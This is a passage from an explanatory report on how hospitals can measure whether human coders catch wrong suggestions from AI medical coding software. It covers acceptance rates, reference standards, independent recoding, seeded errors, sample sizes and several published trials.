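On that assumption, review reduces errors only when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If *e* is 5%, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors must wrongly reject less than about 1% of correct suggestions for review to reduce errors. A reviewer who rejected one suggestion in 20 at random would also have an acceptance rate of 95%.

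### An upper limit on the catch rate

An acceptance rate can still prove that review is failing, provided that the hospital knows *e*. The share of suggestions that the reviewer rejects is

1 − *A* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The last term can't be negative, so *ed* can't be more than 1 − *A*. Dividing by *e* gives

*d* ≤ (1 − *A*)/*e*

Suppose 10% of suggestions are wrong and the reviewer accepts 98%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 100 are wrong and the reviewer rejects 20. Even if all 20 rejections are justified, 80 wrong codes get through, so the catch rate is at most 20%. If the 20 rejections include 1% of the 900 right codes, the reviewer caught only 11 wrong codes, and the catch rate is 11%.

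The limit is most useful when the software is often wrong and the acceptance rate is high. On complex admissions in South Australia, about 35% of CODEXA's suggestions were wrong. A department that accepted 90% of suggestions like those would catch at most 29% of the errors. When *A* is 95% and *e* is 5%, the limit is 100%, so reviewers could be catching any share of the errors, and the limit doesn't distinguish between the two reviewers in the table.

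The value of *e* has to come from an independent source. A manager who estimates it from the coders' own rejections sets *e* equal to 1 − *A*, so the limit is 100% however badly the coders check. According to For The Record, the Cleveland Clinic study avoided this problem by scoring the software against codes that the clinic's coding leaders and quality team had validated.

An estimate of *e* from one hospital may be far off at another. The best version of the main model that Dai and colleagues tested had a precision of 80.7% on records from the hospital where they trained it and 68.5% at a second hospital, so *e* was about 19% at the first and 32% at the second. With an acceptance rate of 95%, the catch rate could be at most 26% at the first hospital and 16% at the second.

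Small samples add uncertainty. If an independent check of 200 suggestions finds 20 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 15%. With 98% acceptance, the maximum share of errors that reviewers could have caught would then be between 13 and 30%, which is still alarmingly low.

### Why the rate goes up

The acceptance rate rises when the software improves, but also when reviewers stop checking. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, and coders reject 70% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, the acceptance rate is 91.2% and 30 wrong codes remain per 1,000 suggestions. If an update halves the software's error rate and coders check as carefully as before, the acceptance rate rises to 94.6% and the number of wrong codes falls to 15.

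Suppose instead that the software stays the same but the coders get a higher target. They reject fewer codes, both right and wrong, so the catch rate falls to 45% and the false rejection rate to 1%. Acceptance again rises to 94.6%, but 55 wrong codes per 1,000 remain. A manager watching the acceptance rate would see the same improvement in both cases.

The acceptance rate also changes little when the catch rate changes, because usually only a minority of suggestions are wrong. With *e* at 5%, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20% raises acceptance by only three percentage points. A change in the mix of patients could easily hide a rise that small.

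The acceptance rate counts only codes that the software suggested, so omission errors don't affect it. A coder who made every correction to the hip patient's list but missed the fall would have the same acceptance rate as one who also found the fall. This gap is large because missed codes were most of the errors on the MedCode benchmark.

Counting the codes that coders add by hand is only a partial remedy, because the count falls both when the software finds more of the codes and when coders stop looking for missing ones. Dolbey's measure of accuracy has the same weakness, because the software looks perfect if a coder never adds anything.

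### Differences between types of code

A single acceptance rate also averages over codes that the software handles very differently. In Dai and colleagues' trial records, the model's precision was 92.9% on the 50 most common codes and 80.7% on all codes. Lu and colleagues checked whether the software's codes and the coder's codes put each stay in the same broad disease category. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for infectious diseases but only 0.30 for eye diseases.

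The average can be misleading, as a hypothetical list of 1,000 suggestions shows. Suppose 800 are common codes, of which 2% are wrong, and 200 are rare codes, of which 30% are wrong. The overall error rate is 7.6%. If coders accept 98% of each kind, they can catch at most 26% of all the errors, but less than 7% of those in the rare codes, where most of the errors are.

Coders sometimes reject suggestions even when the software has read the record correctly. Wilcox describes emergency visits for injuries in which the software correctly picked up conditions from the patient's history, and coders rightly rejected them because the doctors hadn't addressed those conditions during the visit.

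A low acceptance rate isn't proof of careful review. If the software is designed to suggest too many codes, a coder can reject dozens of codes for old allergies and family illnesses out of habit and still accept a false pneumonia code. It's therefore worth calculating the acceptance rate separately for the codes where an error would matter most.

### When accepted codes become the answer key

The problem gets worse when a hospital or vendor treats accepted codes as correct and uses them to score the software, because the software then scores higher when coders check less. In the earlier example, where 10% of suggestions were wrong and coders accepted 98%, the software would appear to be 98% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%.

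Lu and colleagues' study has a version of this problem. The coders verified the software's output, so their codes weren't independent of it. When the two disagreed on the main diagnosis, a coder rechecked the record to see whether the software's answer was acceptable, and the researchers adjusted the results. They describe no such check when the two agreed. The recheck could therefore raise the agreement figure but not lower it, and any error the coder had accepted from the software counted as a success.

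Dai and colleagues also tested models on records from their live trial, apparently scoring them against the codes that the trial's coders had settled on. Some of those coders had seen suggestions from a model called BioMistral, which could have inflated its score, but there is little sign that it did. BioMistral's F1 was 0.026 lower on the trial records than on older ones, and the F1 scores of three similar models whose suggestions the coders never saw fell by 0.024 to 0.037. But the coders used BioMistral in only some weeks of the trial, so this is weak evidence that scores would not be inflated in a department that uses one model all the time.

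Using accepted codes to retrain or adjust the software can make its errors permanent. Dolbey's staff use dashboards of missed, suggested and unused codes to tailor the software to each hospital. This works well if coders reject bad suggestions. But if they keep accepting a pneumonia code when the doctor has ruled pneumonia out, the dashboard won't show a fault, and a model trained on those records will learn to suggest the code in such cases. The acceptance rate could then rise while accuracy falls. Apparently no one has published measurements of how often this happens in coding departments.

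### What to log beside it

Time per record is the easiest measure to add, since Dolbey's software already logs when a coder enters and leaves each account. Faster work isn't a warning sign in itself, because 3M found in an analysis of more than 25 million records that accepting a suggestion takes about half as long as working out the code by hand. But a coder who approves a long inpatient record in 15 seconds can't have read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that the coder did read the record, because they may have been on the phone.

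Averages hide the approvals that matter most here, the ones given without reading. Dai and colleagues dropped the fastest and slowest 2.5% of times before comparing their groups, as is normal when comparing averages. A manager looking for unread approvals should instead start with the fastest 2.5%.

It also helps to log whether the coder opened the source text. Some tools are meant to make opening it unnecessary. *MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a Chinese system that shows evidence beside each suggested code. Coders rated the evidence, and the top rating meant that they could trust the code without reading the rest of the record. A coder who skipped the rest of the hip patient's record would miss the fall. 3M's tool already records whether a coder accepted a suggestion from a list of codes or from the evidence in the document, which gives a rough idea of who is looking at the text. However, a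 coder may open a document without reading it, and coders who know that managers count openings may do so just for the log.

Many models can also attach a confidence score to each suggestion. If low-confidence suggestions really are wrong more often, reviewers who check should accept fewer of them. An acceptance rate of 97% at every level of confidence would suggest that reviewers aren't checking or that the scores are useless. An independent check of some low-confidence suggestions would show which. If 20% of them were wrong, reviewers who accepted 97% of them would be catching at most 15% of the errors. Comparing acceptance rates across confidence levels doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors in high-confidence suggestions. And if reviewers can see the scores, a lower acceptance rate for low-confidence suggestions may only mean that they are following the scores.

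Differences between reviewers are harder to interpret. 3M Health Information Systems' *Coder variability* recommends tracking how widely coders' agreement with the software varies, and treats a wide spread as a sign that a hospital may need standard procedures. It calls coders with unusually low agreement "low performer outliers." But some of them may be the department's best checkers, and a manager who pressed them to agree more often would make the review worse.

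To compare coders fairly, the hospital must assign records at random, so that everyone faces the same error rate, *e*. Differences in catch rate can then change their acceptance rates by at most *e*. If 10% of suggestions are wrong and one coder accepts 95% while another accepts 70%, catching more errors can explain at most 10 points of the 25-point gap. Leaving chance aside, the other 15 or more must come from the second coder rejecting more correct codes.

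## How to measure the errors reviewers catch

To measure a catch rate, a hospital has to know which suggestions were wrong, and it can't learn that from the reviewers it is testing. It first has to define an error and decide whose answer counts as correct. Then it chooses a way to find wrong suggestions, sets the sample size, scores the reviewers, and breaks the results down by error type and workload.

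Much of the method comes from government statistical offices, which have long employed clerks to turn written answers about jobs, industries and causes of death into codes. Their studies measured how well people check codes that other people assigned, so applying the results to software's suggestions is an inference.

### Define an error

Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, judges coding errors against the description the coder was given. If a dentist answers "brain surgeon" on a census form, a coder who enters the code for brain surgeon has made no error. By the same rule, if a doctor writes "left" about a broken right hip, the error is in the record and shouldn't count against the reviewer.

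The hospital also has to decide how many characters of a code must match. The software's fracture code for the hip patient, S72.009A, had the first five characters right and the sixth wrong. An auditor who compared only the first three would count it as correct.

Some wrong codes matter more than others. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) examined coding at the National Center for Health Statistics, the American agency that codes death certificates. The coders got 4.27% of individual conditions wrong, but the underlying cause of death, which a computer usually derived from those codes, was wrong 2.21% of the time. A hospital can make the same distinction by counting all wrong codes and, separately, the ones that change the payment group.

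Reviewers can also notice an error but correct it wrongly. For example, a coder might change S72.009A, which doesn't specify which femur is fractured, to S72.001A, which specifies the right, when the fracture is in the left. The catch rate counts this as a catch, so it's worth also recording how many wrong suggestions were changed to the correct code.

### Build a reference standard

The *reference standard* is the set of codes treated as correct when a study or audit scores reviewers. A common way to build one is to have three experienced coders code each record separately and take the majority answer.

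Majority votes among coders are an imperfect guide to the correct code. In a Swedish study of the 1965 census, three especially skilled coders all chose the same industry code in only 475 of 553 cases, or 86%. When two coders outvoted a third at NCHS, an expert working alone accepted the majority code about 80% of the time and the minority code 23% of the time, sometimes accepting both. A split vote should therefore go to another expert rather than be decided by the majority.

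Lyberg gives an example of how a majority of coders can be wrong. One instruction tells coders to use code 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later one tells them to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote a colleague who read both. If the software makes the same mistake, a reviewer who corrects it will be scored, against the majority's code, as rejecting a correct suggestion.

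Some records have more than one acceptable answer. Harris and French let their experts enter alternatives, and at least one expert did so on 684 of 8,973 death certificates. Both did so on only 114, so they often disagreed about which records were ambiguous. The reference standard needs a way to mark disputed codes so that the scorer can report results with and without them.

### Audit the finished records

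The cheapest method is to extend the audits that most hospitals already run, in which an auditor reads a finished record and its codes together. A finished record shows only the errors that the reviewer missed, so the auditor also needs the software's original list of codes to see which errors the reviewer removed.

The larger problem is that the auditor sees the codes. Statistical offices call this *dependent verification*, and they found decades ago that checkers who can see an answer tend to leave it alone:

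| Source | What the coders coded | Errors found or removed by checkers who saw the code |
|---|---|---|
| Lyberg, 1965 Swedish census | Relationship to head of household | 53% |
| Lyberg, 1965 Swedish census | Industry | 34% |
| Harris and French | Conditions on death certificates | 69% |

The two Swedish figures are net reductions. Checking cut errors from 19 to 9 on the household question, which coders find easy, and from 80 to 53 on industry, which they find hard. In the experiments in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, checkers who saw the first code missed at least half of the errors. Kenneth Harris reports in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* miss rates as high as 70% in studies at the US Census Bureau and NCHS.

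The 69% was probably a best case. The checkers in that study were among the unit's most accurate coders, they knew researchers would analyze their work, and they had no production target. In 1973, by contrast, NCHS paid significant cash awards for above-average volume, hardly anyone reviewed the checkers' work, and checkers had to retype a record only if they changed it. Harris and French thought it reasonable to assume that checkers under those conditions mostly agreed with what they saw.

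In 1974 NCHS switched to checkers who could not see the original codes, and the measured error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%, although the staff and coding instructions were almost the same. Errors that the 1973 checkers missed probably explain part of the rise. But those checkers could also change an ambiguous code without charging the coder with an error, which would have lowered the 1973 rate.

An auditor who misses errors makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose the software makes 100 wrong suggestions and the reviewer catches 60. If the auditor finds only half of the remaining 40, the hospital will count 80 errors and report a catch rate of 75% instead of 60%.

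Poor auditing can also let a bad batch pass. One NCHS plan sampled 90 codes and accepted the batch if the checker found no more than seven errors. Harris calculated that if 14% of the codes were wrong, a perfect checker would accept the batch about 5% of the time, while a checker who missed half the errors would accept it 71% of the time.

### Recode the records independently

In independent recoding, a second coder works without seeing the software's suggestions or the reviewer's codes, so neither can influence the second coder's choices. The hospital then compares the three lists, and an adjudicator settles the differences.

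The adjudicator can be influenced too. At NCHS, experts who could see two coders' conflicting codes were more likely to accept both than experts who worked alone. It therefore makes sense to show the adjudicator the competing codes in random order, without saying which came from the software.

Harris and French compared several ways of estimating the original coders' error rate on the same certificates:

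| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Expert working alone, corrected for the expert's own errors (best estimate) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority rule | 3.75% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert ruling only on their disagreements | 3.05% |
| Checker who saw the original codes | 4.24% |
| The same, adjusted for ambiguous cases | 3.67% |

Majority rule recorded about 88% as many errors as the best estimate, and the two-coder method recorded about 71% as many. These percentages compare totals and don't show what share of the actual errors each method found, because a method can also record errors that coders didn't make.

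The last two rows show how misleading a total can be. The checkers who saw the codes came within 0.03 points of the best estimate by luck. They found 811 of 1,180 real errors and missed 369, but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, which brought their total to 1,168. A hospital therefore has to compare results code by code, because two error rates that agree don't prove that the checkers found the right errors.

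The two-coder method gave the lowest figure because nobody looked at a code when both coders had made the same mistake. But it is much cheaper. When NCHS adopted a version of it in 1982, Harris expected only 6.7% of codes to need a third opinion. Together with smaller samples, the change cut the yearly cost of measuring coding quality by 75%. A hospital could keep most of that saving and still look for shared mistakes by sending the adjudicator a random sample of the codes everyone agreed on.

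Recoding costs more than auditing. In the 1965 Swedish census, checking added more than 20% to the cost of coding even though the checkers could see the codes. Statistics Sweden preferred independent checking for its 1970 census but couldn't afford to use it throughout.

### Seed known errors

In the third method, the hospital creates wrong suggestions itself, so nobody has to search for them. It places these *seeded errors* in the work queue to test whether the reviewer catches them. The catch rate is the number caught divided by the number planted.

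Planting known errors to measure how many get caught dates back to at least 1959, when A. J. McKeon wrote a paper, cited by Harris, on estimating error rates "by means of controlled errors." Airport X-ray machines now routinely add images of weapons to pictures of real bags, record whether the screener reacts, and then reveal that the threat was false.

Statistical offices also used a *master set*, a collection of cases whose correct codes are known. Statistics Sweden built one for its 1970 census and found it most useful for teaching. Because coders know that a master set is a test, it measures what they can do when they try, whereas seeds in the ordinary queue measure their usual performance.

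This works only if the seeds look like the software's real mistakes. Reviewers would catch a pregnancy code for a 68-year-old man almost every time, so it would reveal very little. For the hip patient, a good seed would be the code for the right femur, or the code for pneumonia with the word "pneumonia" highlighted. The best seeds are errors that independent recoding has already found, planted in the same proportions as the software makes them. If the screen normally shows a confidence score, the seed needs a believable one.

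Coders will learn to recognize seeds that repeat the same few codes or look slightly different on the screen, and will tell their colleagues. The hospital can test for this by comparing the share of seeds that coders catch with the share they catch of the real errors found through recoding. If coders catch 90% of the seeds but 60% of the real errors, the seeds are too easy or the coders have learned to spot them.

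Planting too many seeds is also a problem, because coders who meet more errors than usual may check more carefully. A coder who finishes two inpatient records an hour completes about 300 a month, so testing that coder with 60 seeds in a month would mean seeding one record in five. At one seed per 50 records, a team of ten coders would meet about 60 seeds a month. At that rate, a manager could score the team monthly but would need about ten months to score one coder.

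A seed must never reach an insurer, because under the False Claims Act a hospital would struggle to describe a code it had planted as an honest mistake. The hospital should hold the claim as soon as it plants the seed, and release it only after removing the wrong code, restoring the right one if the seed replaced it, and recalculating the payment group. It should do this even when the coder caught the seed, and should check whether the coder changed anything else because of it. The hospital must also keep seeds out of any data used to score or retrain the software.

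A safer option is to plant errors in copies of records that the hospital has already billed, because no claims will be sent from the copies. But coders may notice the old discharge dates, and their work on the copies is useful only for the measurement.

Seeding can also measure omission errors. The hospital hides a correct suggestion, such as the code for the patient's fall, and checks whether the coder adds it. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* reports a comparable result from outside coding, where people checking lists of homes added 81% of the missing ones. Coders may add a smaller share, because someone checking a street will walk past a house missing from the list, whereas a coder might never open the page that mentions the fall.

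### Set the size of the sample

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of *wrong* suggestions in the sample. To estimate a catch rate *d* to within a margin *h*, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*h*²

wrong suggestions. For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.01, or about 62. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, the hospital must recode about 62/0.05 = 1,240 suggestions to find that many. At ten suggestions per record, that means 124 records. At Toledo's half hour each, the second coder would need 62 hours, or nearly eight eight-hour days, before any adjudication.

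When the software makes fewer errors, measuring the share that reviewers catch takes more suggestions. With an error rate of 2%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes 3,100 suggestions. With the 35% error rate that CODEXA had on complex admissions in South Australia, it takes fewer than 180. Halving the margin to five points quadruples these numbers.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Ten wrong suggestions from one confusing record, all seen by the same coder, contain much less information than ten from different records. The sample should therefore cover many records and coders, and even then 62 is a minimum.

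| Method | Work needed for 62 wrong suggestions when *e* = 5% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by someone who sees the codes | Check 1,240 suggestions against the records | The auditor misses errors too, so the catch rate looks too high |
| Independent recoding | Code about 124 records again and settle the differences | Coders disagree, and shared mistakes can go unseen |
| Seeded errors | Write, track and remove 62 seeds | Seeds may be easier than real errors, or coders may recognize them |

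Seeding needs the least labor, but it measures only the catch rate. It doesn't show how often the software is wrong or how often reviewers reject correct suggestions, and a hospital needs both figures to know whether review helps. A sensible approach is to do a large round of independent recoding once or twice a year and, between rounds, seed copies of the errors that the recoding found.

### Score the reviewers and test whether review helps

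Before review, the share of suggestions that are wrong is *e*. Review leaves *e*(1 − *d*) of them in place and adds (1 − *e*)*f* new errors by rejecting right codes. The total falls only if

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*

which simplifies to the condition in the previous section:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

If software makes 10,000 suggestions and 2% are wrong, it makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch half of those errors but reject 2% of the 9,800 right suggestions remove 100 errors and add 196, so the hospital has 296 errors after review.

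The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors can reject up to 12.5% of correct suggestions and still meet it when the software is wrong 20% of the time, but only 2.6% when it is wrong 5% of the time and 1% when it is wrong 2% of the time. If a department updates its software, review could therefore go from useful to harmful even if the same reviewers work the same way.

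If keeping a wrong code does *w* times as much harm as losing a right one, the left side of the condition becomes *wed*, and the reviewers in the example do as much good as harm when *w* is about 2. The condition leaves out the codes that reviewers add. If the software misses 20 codes for every 100 it suggests and reviewers find half of them, the ten codes they add far outweigh the net loss of about one code per 100 suggestions.

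The NCHS study shows how much wrong corrections could reduce the benefit of review among real medical coders. The checkers caught 811 of 1,180 errors, which would be a reduction of 69% if they had made no wrong corrections. But they also marked 357 right codes as wrong. If each of those had become a wrong code, 726 errors would have remained, a reduction of only 38%. Some of the 357 were probably cases where either code was defensible. Harris and French also call such a large number unusual, since earlier studies had found that checkers hardly ever changed right codes.

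### When experts disagree

Changing the reference standard can reverse a study's conclusion about human review. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from an AI model and once without. The students had no medical training, so the study can't show how accurate professionals would be, but it is useful here because the researchers scored the same decisions against two reference standards.

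The first scoring used the labels in the public repository that supplied the images. Accuracy was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (*p* = 0.002). For the second scoring, a radiologist and two radiology residents graded the images without seeing those labels. They graded 23 of the 50 images as between healthy and diseased, and the main analysis excluded these. On the other 27, accuracy was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.178).

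The gain shrank under the panel's labels largely because the researchers scored fewer images. On the same 27 images, the gain was also not significant under the repository's labels. Most of the original gain came from the 23 unclear images, where the AI, trained on labels from the same repository, moved students toward the repository's answer. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the unclear ones as all healthy or all diseased, the gain wasn't significant either way. The panel members agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.181 across the five grades), so their answers aren't clearly closer to the truth than the repository's.

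The catch rate implied by the study's figures also depends on which images and labels are used. Students rejected 48% of the AI answers that were wrong according to the repository's labels. Counting only the 27 clear images raises this to 56%, and switching to the panel's grades raises it to 65%.

The effect on the net-benefit test is even greater. By the repository's labels, the students' review lowered accuracy from 70% for the AI alone to 65.3%, but by the panel's grades it raised the score from 77.8% to 80.8%.

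The equivalent in a coding department is a disputed diagnosis that one expert would code and another would leave out. The hospital should calculate the catch rate and check the net-benefit condition without these codes, then repeat both steps treating each side's answer as correct in turn. If the conclusion about review changes, the hospital needs a clearer coding rule before it can judge its reviewers. A clearer rule may also help more than retraining them. In a study of the Swedish labor force survey, only about 24% of industry coding errors were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the code list or the aids for using it.

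### Report by error type and workload

Reviewers can have a high overall catch rate and still miss most errors of one type. Suppose three-quarters of the software's errors are unsupported diagnoses, of which reviewers catch 95%, and a quarter are old illnesses coded as current, of which they catch 35%. The overall rate is 80%. A sample of 62 errors would include only about 15 of the second type, too few to estimate its catch rate precisely. A hospital that worries about a particular error should therefore recode extra records where that error is likely or plant more errors of that kind. Hospitals should report omission errors separately, as the share of missing codes that reviewers added.

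The report should also show how busy the reviewers were, because a catch rate measured in a quiet week, or among volunteers with no target, may not hold when the queue is long. The hospital can log each coder's records per hour and whether the coder caught each wrong suggestion, then compare heavy and light shifts. It needs about 80 wrong suggestions at each workload to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

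Busy shifts may also bring harder records, which would lower the catch rate even if coders checked just as carefully. The hospital can reduce this problem by planting the same mix of errors in similar records on busy and quiet shifts. Randomly assigning coders to higher and lower workloads would strengthen the comparison, since the fastest coders may otherwise get the longest queues.

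## What trials of coders working with AI found

Trials of coding software usually report how long coders took and how closely their finished codes matched a reference standard, but neither figure is a catch rate. None of the published accounts of the five trials described here reports a catch rate, although the researchers in four of them seem to have had the data to calculate one.

### What an F1 score leaves out

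The usual accuracy score is F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the codes on a list that are right. *Recall* is the share of the codes a record needs that appear on the list. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. Software that listed only the one code it was surest of would have high precision and poor recall, and software that listed hundreds of codes would have the reverse, so both would get a low F1. Counting codes gives the same result:

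F1 = 2 × right codes / (2 × right codes + wrong codes + missing codes)

The hip patient's record needs six diagnosis codes. The software suggested five, of which two were right. Here is how two coders could improve the list:

| Who produced the list | Right | Wrong | Missing | F1 | Wrong suggestions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.36 | – |
| Coder who corrects every wrong code but never finds the fall | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 of 3 |
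| Coder who finds the fall and corrects the fracture, but keeps the pneumonia and the current cancer | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 of 3 |

Two coders can have nearly the same F1 score even if one of them billed for a pneumonia the patient never had. F1 treats a wrong code and a missing code as equally bad, so coders can make up for accepting bad suggestions by finding codes the software missed.

### Accuracy of the finished codes

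The 22% time saving at the Cleveland Clinic comes from a study that the AHIMA Foundation ran with the clinic, with funding from 3M, which sells coding software. According to Healthcare Innovation's *AHIMA Study* (2013), 12 credentialed coders worked on the same 25 inpatient cases, six with the software and six without. They did this within weeks of the software's arrival and again six months later. The coders with the software were faster, and their recall and precision were no worse.

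"No worse" is a weak finding with only six coders on each side, because ordinary differences between coders could have hidden a modest loss of accuracy. The participants were also skilled. According to ACDIS's *AHIMA study finds CAC successes*, the clinic lets people code inpatient records only after they have shown 95% accuracy. They were using ICD-9, which had far fewer codes than ICD-10.

The coders did improve on the software, which had lower recall and precision on its own. Adding a coder raised the precision of diagnosis codes and the recall of procedure codes. *CAC's Effect on Accuracy Rates* (Roop, 2014) adds that the software's own recall rose over the six months. None of these accounts gives the scores.

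Higher precision suggests that coders deleted wrong diagnoses, but even exact scores wouldn't show what share they deleted. Suppose that 80 of 100 suggested codes were right and that review raised precision from 80% to 90%. If the coders deleted only wrong codes and added none, they removed 11 of the 20 wrong codes, a catch rate of 55%. If they also added 20 right codes that the software had missed, they needed to remove only nine wrong ones, a catch rate of 45%. To measure the catch rate, researchers therefore need to track individual suggestions through to the final list.

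Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested their own software with nine coders at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and published the scores in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*. The most experienced coder set the reference standard. The other eight worked in pairs, and each pair coded ten discharge notes without the software and five others with its suggestions.

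The median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, a statistically significant gain. By the formula above, wrong or missing codes fell from about 40 to about 17 for every 100 correct ones. The median time per note hardly changed, at 5 minutes 39 seconds without the software and 5 minutes 43 seconds with it.

Six of the eight coders improved. The weakest coder's score rose from 0.652 to 0.892, though part of that gain may reflect bad luck in the first round. The strongest coder fell from 0.980 to 0.951, and another fell from 0.848 to 0.827. Both took more than a minute longer per note with the suggestions. With only five assisted notes per coder, drops this small may well be chance, but they could also occur if good coders sometimes gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

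The bigger problem is that the coders saw different notes in the two halves of the test. The second set may have been easier, which would raise their scores even if the software didn't help.

The software had scored an F1 of 0.715 on records from National Taiwan University Hospital, where the researchers trained it. If it did about as well on the New Taipei notes, the coders' finished lists were much better than its suggestions. But these coders scored 0.832 without help. They could have coded each record themselves and used the suggestions to fill gaps, or started from the suggestions and removed the errors. Only the second method depends on catching wrong suggestions, but the scores would look the same either way.

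*MKE-Coder* reports a test with six Chinese coders and 100 records from 22 hospital departments. Two coders with more than five years' experience decided which codes were correct. Two novices (less than two years' experience) and two intermediate coders (two to five years) then coded all 100 records three times: alone, with suggestions from an older model called MSMN, and with MKE-Coder's suggestions and the evidence for each. The rounds were three weeks apart to give the coders time to forget the records.

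With MKE-Coder, the novices were 8.65% more accurate and 34% faster than when they worked alone. The intermediate coders were 3.35% more accurate and 37% faster. Judging from the reported figures, MSMN's suggestions made the novices only about 2% more accurate than when they worked alone and made almost no difference to the intermediate coders' accuracy.

MKE-Coder may have done better because it showed evidence, or just because its codes were better. The test didn't include a version of MKE-Coder without the evidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had only two coders at each level of experience, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

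The larger gain for novices makes sense if the software suggests codes that they haven't learned. But novices are probably least able to tell when a suggestion is wrong. Coders in the test said that seeing evidence made them trust the software more, and that they tolerated its mistakes more when they could see how the mistakes came about. That tolerance does no harm if the coder has noticed the mistake, but the test didn't measure how many mistakes the coders noticed.

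### Where the time was saved

The Cleveland coders saved time and the New Taipei coders didn't, perhaps because the Cleveland records were longer. The average stay in the Cleveland cases was 16 days, according to ACDIS. The New Taipei coders said that a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes, but none averaged more than about eight and a half minutes in the test. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test cases were relatively simple.

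Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, directly tested the effect of note length. Their tool, Easy-ICD, suggests five to seven codes for each note and covers only diseases of the digestive system. They invited more than 100 people in Norway and Sweden, of whom 17 enrolled and 15 produced usable data. Each of the 15 coded ten long discharge notes and then ten short ones, using the tool for only one of the two sets, which gave 300 codings in all. Participants worked online in a single sitting with no quota, and the researchers offered each of them two cinema tickets.

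On the long notes, which averaged 307 words, people with the tool were 123 seconds faster, or 46% less time according to the paper. On the short notes, which averaged 166 words, they were 11 seconds slower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 46% is less solid than it looks, because it comes from comparing two different groups of people:

| Group | Median time, long notes | Median time, short notes |
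|---|---|---|
| First group (6 Norwegians, 3 Swedes) | 270 s without the tool | 119 s with the tool |
| Second group (1 Norwegian, 5 Swedes) | 121.5 s with the tool | 101.5 s without the tool |

The second group was faster both with and without the tool. The notes were in Swedish, so most of the first group were reading a foreign language, though a closely related one. If the groups already differed in speed, that difference would exaggerate the tool's benefit on long notes and hide it on short ones.

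The four medians are consistent with the tool saving about 27% of the time on both long and short notes, if the second group was about 38% faster throughout. This rough calculation assumes that the proportion saved doesn't depend on note length, which is what the trial set out to test. But the medians fit it as well as they fit the published conclusion that the tool helps mainly with long notes. The significance tests also treated every note as independent, although each person coded ten of them.

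Coders were slightly more accurate with the tool. They matched the reference code on 67% of long notes with it and 62% without it, and on 70% of short notes with it and 60% without it. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the short-note results are compatible with anything from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of 26. The reference codes came mainly from one senior Swedish coder, so some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion. In an earlier technical test, the software's top five suggestions scored an F1 of 0.88, which suggests that the right code was on the screen more often than coders chose it.

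A menu of codes also complicates the catch rate. Suppose the screen lists six codes and one of them is right. A coder who picks a single wrong code has still rejected four of the five wrong suggestions, so the catch rate is 80% even though the record is now wrong. For tools like Easy-ICD, a better test is how often coders pick a listed code when all the listed codes are wrong. The trial's software logged whether people accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the paper doesn't divide the suggestions into right and wrong.

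The notes were also very short by hospital standards. At about 240 words a minute, a 307-word note takes 77 seconds to read, so even the people who had the tool and finished in two minutes had time to read all of it. The Chinese records used to develop MKE-Coder averaged more than 80,000 words. Nobody coding a record that long reads every page, with or without software, and saving a third of the time probably means reading even fewer. Whether that does any harm depends on what the skipped pages contain, and a test with one-page notes can't measure it.

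Some of the largest speed claims are for software working without a reviewer. *Construction of a semi-automatic ICD-10 coding system* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of text-matching rules built for daily use at a hospital in Chongqing, China. According to Chomutare and colleagues, the system assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months and was 100 times faster than manual coding, with an F1 of about 0.61. At that score, there are about 128 wrong or missing codes for every 100 right ones. A person who had to find and fix them would use up much of the time the software saved.

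Hospitals' own accounts of speed include even less information about errors. Children's Medical Center Dallas installed 3M's software in 2012, aiming to raise productivity by 30%, maintain accuracy and increase its case mix index by 5%. Texas was changing how it paid children's hospitals at the time, which made complete coding more valuable. Roop relays the hospital's report that productivity rose by 30% and that it cut five contract coding positions. Like Eastern Maine Medical Center, it used at least part of the gain to reduce staffing.

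By the end of the first year, the Dallas coders were also recording three more diagnoses per inpatient than before, and the case mix index had risen by more than the hospital had hoped. The hospital says its data now reflect how sick its patients are. But the account includes no independent recoding to show whether the extra diagnoses were real, which is the same question that divides American insurers and hospitals over AI-assisted coding. The hospital kept its policy that coders are responsible for the accuracy of the codes, but that policy doesn't establish how many errors they find.

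### Thirteen weeks of routine work

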